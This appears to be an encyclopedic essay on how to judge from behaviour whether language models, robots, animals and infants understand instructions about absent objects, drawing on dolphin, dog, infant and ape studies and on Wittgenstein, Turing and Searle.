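# Behavioural criteria for understanding in language models

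## What is being asked when we ask whether a model understood an instruction?

Behavioural criteria for understanding are standards for judging from behaviour whether a person, animal or machine has understood something. Psychologists need them for animals and infants, who cannot explain themselves, and researchers now also apply them to language models. These models can respond sensibly to instructions about things that are out of sight, that they have never perceived, or that do not exist. People disagree about whether a correct response shows understanding, partly because they mean different things by "understanding". Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that the word has no agreed definition. Citing a framework by Huili Chen and colleagues, they add that the same machine can meet a definition based on its abilities and fail one based on its internal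 representations.

A single household instruction is enough to bring out most of the difficulties: "Put the green mug on the shelf."

### How a language model comes to follow instructions

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it to predict text and then usually train it further to follow instructions. A text-only model is trained only on text and takes only text as input. A multimodal model also takes images, sound or video.

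Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". During the first stage, pretraining, the network receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this with the token that did come next and adjusts the parameters to make that token a little more probable. The quantity that training maximises, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write it, is

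$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens that the network takes into account, and $\Theta$ stands for the parameters. The text can run to trillions of tokens.

If a sentence begins "She rinsed the green mug and put it on the", training favours whatever word the writer used next, and nothing in the formula refers to mugs. Some critics infer that a network trained this way cannot understand anything. Keller and Eisenmann reject this inference by comparing training with evolution, whose simple objectives of surviving and reproducing led to animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The comparison seems fair, but it shows only that a simple objective allows for complicated processing, not that a given model contains it.

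At this stage the network continues text rather than answering it. Given the instruction about the mug, it might well produce another chore, as if continuing a note on a fridge. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Human raters then judge how well its outputs match what the developers want, and another round of training makes the preferred kind more likely. In mathematics and programming, software that checks answers can supply the reward instead. For a text-only model, none of this training involves an actual kitchen, and a good reply about a mug is text that resembles the examples and that raters like.

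### One instruction, four listeners

An object is absent if the listener cannot perceive it when the instruction arrives. An absent mug is *hidden* if the listener has perceived it before. It is *unseen* if the listener has never perceived it and knows of it only from words. It is *missing* if the instruction implies that it is there but it is not. Whether a mug is hidden or unseen depends on the listener, so a mug in the dishwasher is hidden from the person who loaded it and unseen by a caller in another town.

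| Listener | The mug is | A correct response | An incorrect response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person in the kitchen who put the mug in the dishwasher an hour ago | hidden | Opens the dishwasher and puts the mug on the shelf | Looks at the bare table and gives up |
| A person on the telephone who has never been in the kitchen | unseen | Explains that they are somewhere else, or passes the request to someone in the kitchen | Answers "Done" |
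| A text-only model | unseen, like every other object | A reply that it cannot move things; or, if the user is describing an imaginary kitchen, an updated description with the mug on the shelf | A report that it has moved a real mug |
| A robot in a kitchen with no green mug | missing | Searches, then reports that there is no green mug | Closes its gripper on nothing, or shelves a blue bowl |

A text-only model can correctly respond either by refusing or by playing along in an imaginary kitchen, depending on what the user intends. The refusal is nearly worthless as a test of understanding, because "I cannot move physical objects" is the right reply to any instruction to move an object and need not depend on the word "mug". The imaginary kitchen is a better test, because the user can go on to ask what is on the shelf now, or what happens to the mug if the shelf collapses.

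A robot cannot tell from a single camera image whether a mug is inside a closed cupboard or does not exist. *VLN-NF* (2026), a test for robots that navigate by spoken or written directions, therefore requires the robot to explore before it answers NOT-FOUND. Simply adding that answer to the list of possible outputs can make a system give up too early and treat hidden objects as missing. The situation is realistic. *VLN-NF* cites a psychological study in which people misremembered an item's location in about one of every seven trials, so an honest speaker will sometimes send a robot to the wrong room.

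A false-premise instruction presupposes something untrue of the situation, as the instruction to the robot in the table does. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of whether robots decline when they should, uses the term slightly more narrowly. It puts missing objects in a separate category and keeps "false premise" for instructions that the robot could otherwise carry out but that the scene contradicts, such as an order to take the mug down from the shelf when the mug is standing on the table. The correct response on the benchmark is to abstain.

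### Where a right answer can come from

If the mug does end up on the shelf, that one correct result doesn't show how the listener arrived at it. Van Duijn and colleagues make a similar point about a psychological test used on language models. They note that a model can reach the same answer by keeping track of the facts in the story, by having been trained on the test and its answers, or by relying on surface features of the wording that tend to go with the right answer.

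The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. A commission of experts was satisfied. But as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, Hans failed when the psychologist Oskar Pfungst arranged for the questioner not to know the answer. He had been reading small cues in the questioner's posture.

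*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The model could pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket when told to. With the bottle removed, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped the air. With the bottle back and the instruction replaced by a string such as "xxx", the arm made almost the same movement as before. On the original task alone, the robot would have appeared to follow the instruction.

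A learned response is a correct output that comes from an association formed in training and that fails when the familiar cues change. The failure matters more than the training, since people also learn to obey instructions, often by repetition, and we don't conclude from this that they fail to understand them. In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in the 1930s, Wittgenstein describes two ways of looking at such teaching. It can be a drill, which he compares to wiring a switch to a bulb, or it can supply a rule that the pupil goes on to use. He asks whether the rule plays a part in what the pupil does now, and sets aside the history of the teaching. So "it was only trained to do that" is not an objection to saying that a language model understood an instruction unless the model has been shown to fail when the cues change.

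His example of the difference is a pupil who is asked to square 1, 2, 3 and 4 and writes 1, 4, 9 and 16. The answers accord with the rule of squaring, but also with any number of other rules that give the same answers for those four numbers and different answers for others. More questions will rule out more of these alternatives, though never all of them, and in practice a test rules out the ones its designer thought of.

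Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply a similar standard to addition. A network that relied on a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle a sum outside the table. A network with a general procedure would be competent, even if people add quite differently. On this view, competence depends on how widely the method applies, not on whether it resembles human thinking.

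### When a failure misleads

Interpreting a model's failures requires as much care as interpreting its successes. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on one occasion under particular conditions. Millière and Rathkopf define both without referring to what a machine "knows". Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while one who knows the material but freezes in the exam performs badly despite having it. They complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction, explaining away successes and taking failures at face value.

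An experiment by Hu and Frank shows that asking a model about grammar can mask its sensitivity to grammar. They asked models to answer 1 or 2 to say whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence. They also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences, without asking a question. This direct comparison often gave better results, because answering the question placed an extra demand on the models.

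The problem is more acute with human patients, because they may not be trying. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) points out that a low score on a memory test can reflect memory impairment, but also poor concentration, refusal or deliberate underperformance. Clinical neuropsychologists therefore check separately whether the score is valid. One check is a recognition test with two options per question, on which it is hard to score far below chance without knowing the answers. Similarly, if someone is asked fifty times to choose the green mug from a pair and picks the other one nearly every time, they can tell which is green.

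This distinction can be abused, because a claim of competence cannot be tested if every failure has an excuse. Millière and Rathkopf accept an excuse only if the extra demand actually lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capacity in question. A weak gripper that drops the mug is an acceptable excuse, but an inability to tell mugs from bowls is not, because the instruction requires telling them apart.

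### Criterion and evidence

So far behaviour has served as evidence of understanding, good or bad, but it might sometimes be more than that. Wittgenstein explains the difference with a disease. If medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, then finding the bacillus is a *criterion* of angina, since it is what having angina amounts to. An inflamed throat is only a *symptom*. Experience has shown that it accompanies the disease, so inferring angina from it is a hypothesis that could turn out false. The wording of a question does not always show whether the answer should be a criterion or a symptom, though Hertzberg, in *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices*, observes that "What makes you think …?" is typically a request for evidence.

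On one view, the person who went to the dishwasher and put the mug on the shelf understood the instruction because understanding it consists in doing this and being able to do similar things in other circumstances. Someone who then asks whether she really understood must point to some further thing that she could not do. On another view, her behaviour is a sign of a state or process inside her. This view allows that the sign could mislead, because a machine might behave correctly by using a look-up table. It also allows for John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book and understands none of them.

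Wittgenstein argues against the second view, that the listener needs an inner picture of the mug. Someone told to "fetch me a red flower from that meadow" could do it with a red image in mind or a colour chart in hand, but people usually just go, look about and pick a flower. And if obeying an order required an image first, nobody could obey the order to imagine a red patch without having already imagined one. The view is tempting because a person can think of someone who is thousands of miles away, or dead, and it is natural to suppose that an inner picture stands in for whoever is absent. The argument shows that the picture is not required, but leaves open whether something else inside the listener matters.

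Wittgenstein also grants that doctors use disease names without settling which signs are criteria and which are symptoms, and he sees no great harm in it. The same looseness about "understand" does little harm with people, since someone who talks sensibly about mugs can almost always find one and pick it up. A language model may do one of these things but not the others, in which case it matters which of them "understand" was meant to cover.

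### Understood in which sense?

*The Singleton Fallacy* (Sahlgren and Carlsson, 2021) argues that much of the debate wrongly assumes that understanding is a single thing. Its example is the instruction "perform a backflip and land in a split". A person might show that they understand it by using the phrase correctly in an essay on acrobatics, pointing to someone doing the movement, drawing it, doing it themselves, or trying and falling over. A person who answers with an obscenity or leaves the room seems not to have understood, unless the speaker meant the instruction as an insult, in which case the response shows that the person understood it very well.

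Sahlgren and Carlsson draw four types of understanding from such cases. Understanding *within language* is being able to use an expression in coherent text. *Referential* understanding is being able to identify or visualise the things and situations it describes. *Social* understanding is grasping what the speaker intends. *Performative* understanding, which they call a "possible" fourth type, is being able to carry out the action, or at least attempt it. All four appear in their February 2021 preprint, but in the journal version that September they dropped the backflip example and the performative type, and recommended asking to what extent, and in which way, a model understands. The fourth type is worth keeping for instructions, since an instruction is a request for something to happen.

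The person on the telephone can describe how the kitchen would look with the mug on the shelf, and may guess that the speaker wants it out of a toddler's reach. She could pick out the mug if she were there, but she cannot move it over the telephone. A text-only model may match her descriptions and even her guess about the toddler, but Sahlgren and Carlsson accept that it could not recognise a real object or act on one. It may have understood the instruction in the first sense, but it has not understood it in the referential and performative senses.

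A weakness of the list is that almost any system can earn credit somewhere on it. Performative understanding, for example, concerns carrying out the action that the words mention. The arm in *LIBERO-PRO* could generously be credited with this for putting the salad dressing in the basket, but it made nearly the same movement when the words were "xxx". A fluent paragraph about mugs needs the same kind of check before it counts as understanding within language.

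## How has understanding of absent objects been tested in animals and infants?

Dolphins and one-year-olds cannot report what they understood, so psychologists have spent decades devising behavioural tests of understanding for them, many of which use absent objects. A listener who reaches for a visible mug on hearing "mug" may be reacting to the mug as much as to the word. If the mug is out of sight, the response depends more on the word. In 1960 the linguist Charles Hockett listed displacement, the ability to communicate about things that are not present, among the design features of human language.

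Reaching the right absent object is not enough to show understanding. A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a dance that indicates distance and direction, and other bees then fly to food they have never perceived. Few people would say that the bees understand a word for nectar. *Thinking About Dolphins* (Wexler, 1994) reports the psychologist Louis Herman's observation that a bee can give only positive reports, so it has no way to indicate that the nectar is gone.

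### Reporting that something is not there

At his laboratory in Honolulu, Herman and his colleagues taught a bottlenose dolphin called Akeakamai, or Ake, a small language of arm and hand gestures. Ake learned signs for objects, such as a hoop or a surfboard, and for actions, such as fetching something or jumping over it. If she swam through a hoop floating in front of her, the sight of it might have helped trigger the response. Herman and Paul Forestell therefore taught her to answer a question about objects instead, and published the results in 1985.

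Herman describes the procedure in *Intelligence and rational behaviour in the bottlenosed dolphin*. Ake, a dolphin, faced an experimenter who stood outside the pool wall. The experimenter showed her one to three objects and threw each over her head into the pool. The experimenter then made the sign for an object, which may or may not have been among those thrown, followed by a sign meaning "question". Ake pressed a paddle on her right to answer yes, the object was in the pool, or one on her left to answer no.

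*What Laboratory Research has Told Us about Dolphin Cognition* (Herman, 2010) reports that, with a single object in the tank, the dolphin Ake was correct on 92 per cent of the 36 trials in which the named object was present and 94 per cent of the 18 trials in which it was absent. With three objects in the tank, her scores fell to 72 and 78 per cent, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A preference for the right-hand paddle can't explain these scores, because it would have made her wrong on every trial in which the object was absent.

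Dolphins can find objects by echolocation, so Ake might have been scanning the pool and reporting what she detected. Forestell (1988), in *Reporting on relationships between symbolically-named objects by a dolphin (Tursiops truncatus)*, checked this by varying where the objects went. He threw some into the tank and returned others to an assistant outside it. Others went behind a wall where Ake could not see them, or across the pool's connecting channels so that they landed outside the tank on the far side. Her answer seemed to depend on whether she had seen the object pass over her head as if on its way into the tank. She did not need to see or hear it when she was asked. She was answering from memory, and could wrongly assume that an object thrown over the tank had landed in it.

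Forestell found that waiting 5, 10 or 15 seconds before asking made no significant difference to Ake's accuracy, but that adding objects reduced it markedly and that she did best with the objects she had seen last. This pattern suggests a more modest reading of the test, because an earlier dolphin at the laboratory, Kea, had shown the same advantage for the latest items in a task of the same form. Kea heard a list of sounds and then indicated whether a further sound had been on it. But she could compare one sound with another, whereas a gesture for a ball need not look like a ball. Ake had to get from the gesture to a memory of the object, though the test does not show how detailed that memory was.

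Unintended cueing, as in the case of the horse Clever Hans, is harder to rule out. Herman describes the same experimenter throwing the objects and asking the question, so the questioner knew the answer. Wexler, who visited the laboratory, saw Herman wearing sunglasses to conceal his eyes as he asked whether there was a Frisbee in the water. The sunglasses would not have hidden his posture, which was the cue that Hans had used.

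Ake responded to some missing objects in a way that nobody had taught her. She already knew instructions that named the destination first, such as "hoop Frisbee fetch", which told her to take the Frisbee to the hoop. Herman's team began giving her these instructions with the paddles available and one or both of the objects missing. If the Frisbee or both objects were missing, Ake pressed the No paddle. Herman expected her to do the same if only the hoop was missing, but the first time this happened, she carried the Frisbee to the No paddle. When the team first told her to take a person floating in the pool to a surfboard that wasn't there, she pushed the person to the No paddle.

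Wexler watched her do this with a Frisbee and an absent surfboard, and Herman told him that it was spontaneous. But Forestell had described the behaviour in 1988, so Ake had been doing it for at least six years by then, and her earliest responses are better evidence than the one Wexler saw. Even in those, she could have been combining two habits, carrying a Frisbee somewhere and pressing a paddle. Forestell's results make this less likely. When both objects were in the tank, Ake sometimes went to the *Yes* paddle with the object she was supposed to move. In most cases she chose the paddle that matched whether the destination was present, which a simple combination of habits would not explain.

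The dolphins also turned down instructions that were impossible for other reasons. When told to take a window of the tank to a surfboard, they usually stayed where they were and stared at the trainer. Less often, they took a movable object to the surfboard instead. They never tried to fetch the window, whereas the robot arm in *LIBERO-PRO* closed its gripper where the bottle used to be.

### Is "sock" a name or an order to fetch?

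In 2004 Juliane Kaminski and colleagues reported that a border collie called Rico knew the names of more than 200 items. His owner asked for toys that were in another room, so Rico could not see them when he heard the word. He brought the right toy in 37 of 40 attempts, according to Discover's *A Dog Outsmarts Some 3-Year-Olds*. The researchers then put an unfamiliar toy among familiar ones and asked for it with a word he had never heard. He chose the new toy 7 times out of 10, apparently by ruling out the toys whose names he knew. Four weeks later he could still fetch 3 of 6 such toys by name.

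The psychologists Ellen Markman and Maxim Abelev suggested that Rico might have picked the new toy because he liked new toys, and that a reward for the right choice could have taught him its name on the spot. Bloom, in *Can a Dog Learn a Word?*, raised a more basic objection, which applied even to the 37 toys. Rico had learned every item by fetching it, so he might have taken "sock" to mean only "fetch the sock". A child who knows the word can use it to ask for a sock, to point one out, or to comment that there isn't one. Rico's tests could not distinguish a dog that knew names from one that had learned over 200 separate fetching orders.

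Pilley and Reid (2010), in *Border collie comprehends object names as verbal referents*, tried to answer these objections with another border collie, Chaser. They trained her for four to five hours a day over three years and taught her names for 1,022 toys. They counted a name as learned only after Chaser chose the right toy from a group of eight, eight times in a row, which would happen by luck about once in 17 million attempts.

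Pilley and Reid also guarded against unintended cues. Every month they spread sets of 20 toys on a bedroom floor and sent Chaser from the living room to fetch them one at a time. The trainer could see neither the toys nor the dog while Chaser chose. Chaser got at least 18 out of 20 right in all 145 of these tests, as she did when a trainer was present, so she can't have depended on a trainer's glances.

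None of this answered Bloom's objection, because Chaser was still fetching. In a second experiment, Pilley and Reid took three toys, called Lamb, Lips and ABC, and combined their names at random with three commands. "Take" told her to pick the toy up, "paw" to touch it with a front paw, and "nose" to touch it with her nose. Chaser had never heard these commands with these toys. The experimenter knelt behind a cloth barrier, and praised and played with her after every trial, whether or not she had been right, so that she could not learn the answers during the test. Three raters watched a video with the sound off and wrote down what she had done to which toy before they listened to the instructions. They judged all 14 trials correct. The chance of guessing a single trial correctly was one in nine, and all nine combinations came up at least once.

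Chaser had no trouble with "paw Lamb", which suggests that "Lamb" did not mean "fetch Lamb" to her. Pilley and Reid conclude that her words referred to objects. Bloom had also pointed out that children's words stand for categories, so they taught Chaser words for kinds of object. "Ball" covered things of roughly one shape, but "toy" covered things that looked very different and had in common only that Chaser was allowed to play with them.

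A version of Bloom's objection still applies, because "Lamb" might mean "go to Lamb", with the other word telling Chaser what to do when she gets there. In every trial of the experiment, she had to do something to a toy in the same room. In the tests where the toys were out of sight, she only had to fetch them. Pilley and Reid therefore separated the name from the command only for nearby toys, not for absent ones.

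Ake's test, although older, meets Bloom's objection better. She answered by pressing a paddle, which is not an action on a ball, and when she pressed No she was commenting, in a very limited way, on a ball's absence. Her object signs were not tied to particular actions either. The sign for a basket could be part of an instruction to jump over the basket or to put a ball in it, and she had to wait for the rest of the instruction to find out which.

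### Telling an infant about a toy in the next room

Infants begin to respond to talk about hidden objects at about age one. *Semantic priming supports infants' ability to learn names of unseen objects* (Luchkina and Waxman, 2025) reports from earlier work that 12-month-olds who hear the name of an object that has just gone out of sight look at, point to or go to the place where it was.

Infants' ability to understand talk about absent objects is fragile at first. In *Thinking of Things Unseen*, Ganea, Shutts and colleagues describe an experiment in which 13- and 14-month-olds were less likely to look for a toy if reaching it took slightly more effort or if they heard its name after a delay. *What and where in 12-month-old infants' absent reference comprehension* reports that 12-month-olds understood talk about absent new objects better than talk about absent familiar ones, because memories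 of where a familiar object had been before got in the way. Failures like these are weak evidence that the infant didn't understand the name. Keeping track of an object's latest location is a separate skill, so difficulty with it would count as a fair excuse by Millière and Rathkopf's standard.

The successes are also open to question, because an infant who has just watched a toy disappear behind a sofa has the sofa as a reminder, and the name may do little more than prompt the infant to look there. *Sixteen-month-olds comprehend unanchored absent reference* (Luchkina, Xu and colleagues, 2020) removed such reminders. Infants looked at a checkerboard on a screen while a recorded voice spoke six sentences about an object, such as a ball. The screen went blank for a second, then pictures of a ball and a tree appeared in silence. The researchers measured how long each infant looked at the ball.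 In another trial, the same infant heard about a tree and saw the same two pictures, so the researchers could subtract any general liking for balls.

Infants of about 16 months looked longer at a picture when they had just heard about the object in it, and infants of about 13 months did not. This suggests that the older infants did not need to have seen the object recently, but the evidence is not strong. The experiment tested only 41 infants, and the older group's preference was barely statistically significant. Parents reported that 16 of the 20 older infants knew the word "cup", compared with only 8 of the 21 younger ones, so vocabulary could account for part of the difference between the ages. Luchkina and colleagues also acknowledge that the sound of the word might have stayed active in the infants' minds and drawn their eyes to the matching picture by association. They think this is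 unlikely because measurable traces of a word's sound usually fade within a second or so.

Ganea and colleagues made association a less plausible explanation by changing a toy while it was out of the child's sight. An experimenter showed children three stuffed animals, for example two identical green frogs and a pink pig, and taught them that one of the frogs was called Lucy. The child then went to another room to look at a book. An assistant came through with a bucket of water and said she was going to wash the table where the toys were. About two minutes later, she returned and said she had spilled water all over Lucy. When the child went back, the table held a wet frog, a dry frog and a wet pig, and the experimenter asked which one was Lucy.

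Children who are just attracted to wet things should choose the wet frog and the wet pig equally often. Children who remember Lucy but have ignored the news should prefer the dry frog, which looks as Lucy did, or choose between the frogs at random. Only children who have connected the news with Lucy should consistently choose the wet frog. Of the 22-month-olds, 16 out of 20 chose the wet frog. Of the 19-month-olds, 9 out of 20 did, which is about what random choice between the frogs would produce.

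Ganea and colleagues ran two more experiments to find out why the younger children failed. They first removed the pig, in case three toys were too many, but only 8 of 20 children chose correctly. Then, to test whether children understood the sentence about the water, they said it to another group with the toys in view, and 14 of 20 chose correctly. That result falls just short of conventional statistical significance, but it suggests that most 19-month-olds could understand what they were told about Lucy and had trouble applying it to a toy they could not see.

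A child who chooses the wet frog may have changed her idea of Lucy while she was still looking at the book, or she may have remembered the sentence and worked out what it meant only when she saw the toys. The experiment does not distinguish the two, but in both cases she used words to learn something about a particular absent object. The age at which children can do this is less certain. Ganea and colleagues suspected that younger children might succeed at an easier task, and *Sixteen-month-olds can use language to update their expectations about the visual world* (2016) later reported a related ability at 16 months, regardless of vocabulary size.

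The children had played with Lucy before she was hidden. Learning a name for an object the child has not yet seen is harder to explain by association, because the child has nothing to associate the name with. In the early 1990s Dare Baldwin tested something close to this, as Pilley and Reid recount. An experimenter looked into a closed container, said "It's a modi", and then gave the infant a toy from a different container. The infant received the toy from the first container only after ten seconds. Infants took "modi" to be the name of the toy the experimenter had been looking at. If they had attached the word to whatever they saw next, they would have taken it to be the name of the other toy.

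In Luchkina and Waxman's study, infants heard a new word for an object they never saw. In the videos, an actor pointed to an apple, an orange and a banana in turn and named each one. She then turned to an object hidden behind her body and called it "a modi". Afterwards the infants saw two unfamiliar objects, such as a dragon fruit and an ottoman, while a voice asked for the modi. Infants aged 15 months spent about 68 per cent of their looking time on the object from the same category as the familiar ones, which in this example was the dragon fruit.

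One control group saw the same videos but then heard a different new word, and these infants had no reliable preference for the dragon fruit. So watching fruit for half a minute had not by itself made them prefer to look at fruit. The other group saw an unrelated mixture, such as a hat, a truck and a horse, before hearing "modi", and had no preference either, which rules out dragon fruits being nicer to look at. Infants of 12 months looked at the two objects in much the same way whichever group they were in. They still failed after their parents had spent a week reading them a picture book with the relevant words.

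The 15-month-olds learned something about a word whose object they had never seen, but they may not have thought of a particular hidden object. They may have only loosely associated "modi" with fruit because it came after "apple", "orange" and "banana". The actor turned and looked at a hidden object in all three groups, so the experiment cannot show whether the object mattered.

### Asking for grapes that have run out

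Most apes know no human words, so researchers have usually tested whether they can *ask* for something absent. This method also suits infants who do not yet talk. A customer at a buffet can point to an empty tray to ask for more of what was in it. Liszkowski, Schäfer and colleagues tested whether 12-month-olds and chimpanzees would do the same in *Prelinguistic Infants, but Not Chimpanzees, Communicate About Absent Entities*.

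Infants and chimpanzees watched one adult repeatedly ask another for things. The second adult kept desirable objects on one platform (toys for the infants, food for the chimpanzees) and undesirable ones on another (paper towels for the infants, bedding for the chimpanzees). The subject then took the first adult's place. In one condition, the subject had seen a toy or some food being hidden under the platform for desirable objects. In the other, nothing was on or under that platform.

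Infants did about equally well in the two conditions. Ten of 16 pointed to the platform with a toy under it, and 9 of 16 pointed to the empty platform. Nine of 16 chimpanzees pointed to the platform with food under it, but only 3 of 16 pointed to the empty one, and those three did so only after the adult had reminded them and they had pointed elsewhere several times. All the chimpanzees that had not pointed did so once the food was back in view, so they were able and willing to point. Liszkowski and colleagues concluded in 2009 that communication about absent objects had apparently emerged only after the human line split from that of the other apes, some six million years ago.

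Lyn, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Apes Communicate about Absent and Displaced Objects*, disputed the method used by Liszkowski and colleagues, in which the adult took fresh supplies from under a table in the test room. Lyn and colleagues argued that the chimpanzees were pointing to where the rest of the food was, which is a sensible way to ask for it. Liszkowski and colleagues had classified points towards the middle, including points at the table, as unspecific. When Lyn and colleagues kept the extra food outside the testing area, most of their chimpanzees and bonobos pointed at least once to a place where food had been.

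*Communication about absent entities in great apes and human infants* (Bohn, Call and Tomasello, 2015) argued that neither experiment had tested what it was supposed to test. An ape that points to an empty plate may mean "give me a grape", or only "give me something". The subjects in the 2009 experiment had no reason to be specific, because the only alternative was paper towels or bedding. Lyn and colleagues had put food in both places and rewarded pointing to either, so their apes could have learned only that pointing there produced food. The apes pointed to both places equally often.

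Bohn and colleagues let 36 apes choose between two plates on the far side of a window. An ape could ask for food from either plate by putting a finger through the hole in front of it. When a plate was empty, the experimenter refilled it from a store outside the room, always with the same food as before, and after doing this twice stopped and waited. Sometimes one plate had held grapes and the other carrot or apple, which the apes liked less but still ate. Sometimes both plates had held the same food. The critical comparison is between two situations that look identical, with carrots on one plate and nothing on the other. An ape has reason to ask for more from the empty plate if it used to hold grapes, but not if it used to hold carrots, since the other plate still has some.

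The apes pointed 337 times, 321 of them at food they could see. Of the 16 points to an empty plate, 14 came from sessions with two kinds of food, and 13 of those were to the plate that had held grapes. If the apes had pointed there only because they disliked carrots or were repeating their last movement, they should have pointed to an empty plate just as often when both plates had held the same food. When the experiment was repeated, the result was similar, with 15 points to an empty plate when the foods differed and 3 when they were the same. Infants of 12 months, tested with colourful balls instead of grapes and wooden cubes instead of carrots, pointed to an empty plate 14 times when the objects differed and 6 times when they were the same. Bohn and colleagues concluded that at least some apes and some infants ask for specific absent things, though not often. In the first experiment, only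 12 of the 36 apes did so in sessions with two kinds of food.

In the repeat experiment, Bohn and colleagues also continued the test, now with two empty plates, for apes that had eaten everything in view without asking for the missing food. These apes pointed far more readily, but in the sessions with two kinds of food they chose the grape plate 21 times and the other plate 20 times. This part alone would have suggested that apes don't make specific requests. When a piece of carrot is still available, an ape has a reason not to point to an empty plate unless it wants the food that was there.

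In six years, the verdict on apes went from no, to yes, to yes for some apes, occasionally. It changed because the experimenters changed where they kept the spare food and what they left on the other plate. Eight of the chimpanzees took part in both the first and the last of these experiments. *The role of past interactions in great apes' communication about absent entities* later found that apes took account of whether a person knew what had been on the empty plate, and of whether that person could bring more, but failed to combine the two.

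### Four criteria

These experiments yield four things that a listener should be able to do with a word for an absent object:

1. Pick out the object when it reappears, or when it appears for the first time. There should be something else to choose that is just as attractive and, ideally, looks just like the object as the listener last saw it.
2. Report that the object is absent. The listener should also have to report presence on other trials, so that always answering "no" does not work, and should not have to do anything to the object.
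3. Revise what it knows of the object from words alone. The news should concern a change that the listener did not witness, and the test should depend on which object the news was about.
4. Use the word apart from any one command. The word should appear in combinations that the listener has not met before, and the first attempt at each combination should count most.

Some criteria are more demanding than others. Associating a sound with a picture may be enough to meet the first criterion in its simplest form, as Luchkina and colleagues concede about their 16-month-olds. It helps much less with the third, because the child associates Lucy with a picture of a dry frog.

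None of the subjects described here took all four tests. Ake reported absence and understood her signs in new combinations, but nobody told her that her ball had turned red and then asked her to find it. Chaser's toys never went missing, and the children who learned that Lucy was wet did not have to say whether Lucy was there. Using all four tests matters because a separate habit could explain success on any one of them. A listener that passed all four with the same word would need either four habits that happened to agree about the object or some knowledge of the object that all four responses depended on. A text-only model can attempt the last three tests in conversation, but not the first, because no object can come into its view.

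## Is correct behaviour enough, or must something inside be right as well?

A listener that met all four criteria might still be relying on a bundle of habits. Some people would care about this only because habits tend to fail eventually. Others would say that a bundle of habits is not understanding even if it never fails.

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) name the two positions. On an *ability-based* account, a system understands something if it performs well enough over a suitable range of tasks. On a *model-based* account, it understands if it has the right things inside it, such as an accurate representation of the subject. Either account can add a requirement about the system's history or subjective experience.

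Chen and colleagues also recommend stating exactly which system is said to understand and what it is said to understand. If someone claims that a model understands an instruction about a mug, the system might be the trained network alone, or the network together with a camera and a person who helps it. What it is said to understand might be the word "mug", the layout of the kitchen or the speaker's wishes.

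### Understanding as an ability

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He meant it to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too unclear to be worth discussing. The test is difficult because the judge can change the subject at will. For example, the judge could describe a kitchen with a green mug on the shelf, talk about cricket for ten minutes and then ask where the mug is. Turing also pointed out that we can judge whether other people think only by their behaviour. Anyone who requires more than behaviour from a machine therefore has to explain why behaviour is enough for people.

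Turing's test was for intelligence, but Wittgenstein applied similar reasoning to language. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he suggests that for a large class of cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. If so, someone who uses "mug" properly in all sorts of situations has nothing further to grasp. He treats reading similarly. A pupil can read if she produces the right words from a variety of texts that she could not have learned by heart, and her teacher need not look for the moment when a reading mechanism switched on in her head. He considers the objection that we would find such a moment if we knew more about the brain, and asks how people who know so little about it can be so sure.

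*A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* turns these remarks into conditions for machines. The machine must perform language tasks at or near human level, and it must cope with new inputs and, after a little training, with new tasks. Suppose a program translates from Chinese into English as well as a person does, but produces gibberish in the other direction and cannot answer the simplest question about a Chinese text. Few people would say it understands Chinese. In late 2022 the paper's author declined to credit existing language models with understanding, because they still made mistakes with negation that no competent speaker would make. On an ability-based account, better performance can overturn such a verdict without anyone learning more about what happens inside the model.

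### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room, unable to read a word of Chinese. Chinese stories, and questions about them, arrive through a slot. A rule book in English tells him which characters to send back in response to which others, going only by their shapes. His answers are so good that the Chinese speakers outside believe that someone in the room understands the stories. The argument runs as follows:

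1. The man in the room follows a program and gives the right answers.
2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant that he lacks.
4. Running a program that gives the right answers is therefore not enough for understanding.

Searle supports the third step by arguing that a computer handles symbols by their form alone. In his words, such symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics". His conclusion applies to every program, however sophisticated, so it counts against most model-based accounts as well as ability-based ones.

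The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rule book and his notes, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, much as a person understands English although none of her neurons do. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But this answer relies on the man's own report that he doesn't understand Chinese, which is weak evidence about whether something besides his English-speaking self does.

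Supporters of the robot reply would put the program in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols are connected to things. Searle answered that the cameras would only send more symbols through the slot, and that the man in the room would not know he was moving an arm. He assumes that the connection counts only if the man could notice it, which supporters of the robot reply would deny.

*A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception* makes two further objections. The first is that the rule book is rigid. The man would be stuck if he received a character with no entry, whereas a trained network can cope with unfamiliar input. This is a fair criticism of the picture the story suggests, but it weakens the argument only slightly, because a trained network is a long list of numbers and some arithmetic, and a very patient man could do the arithmetic by hand.

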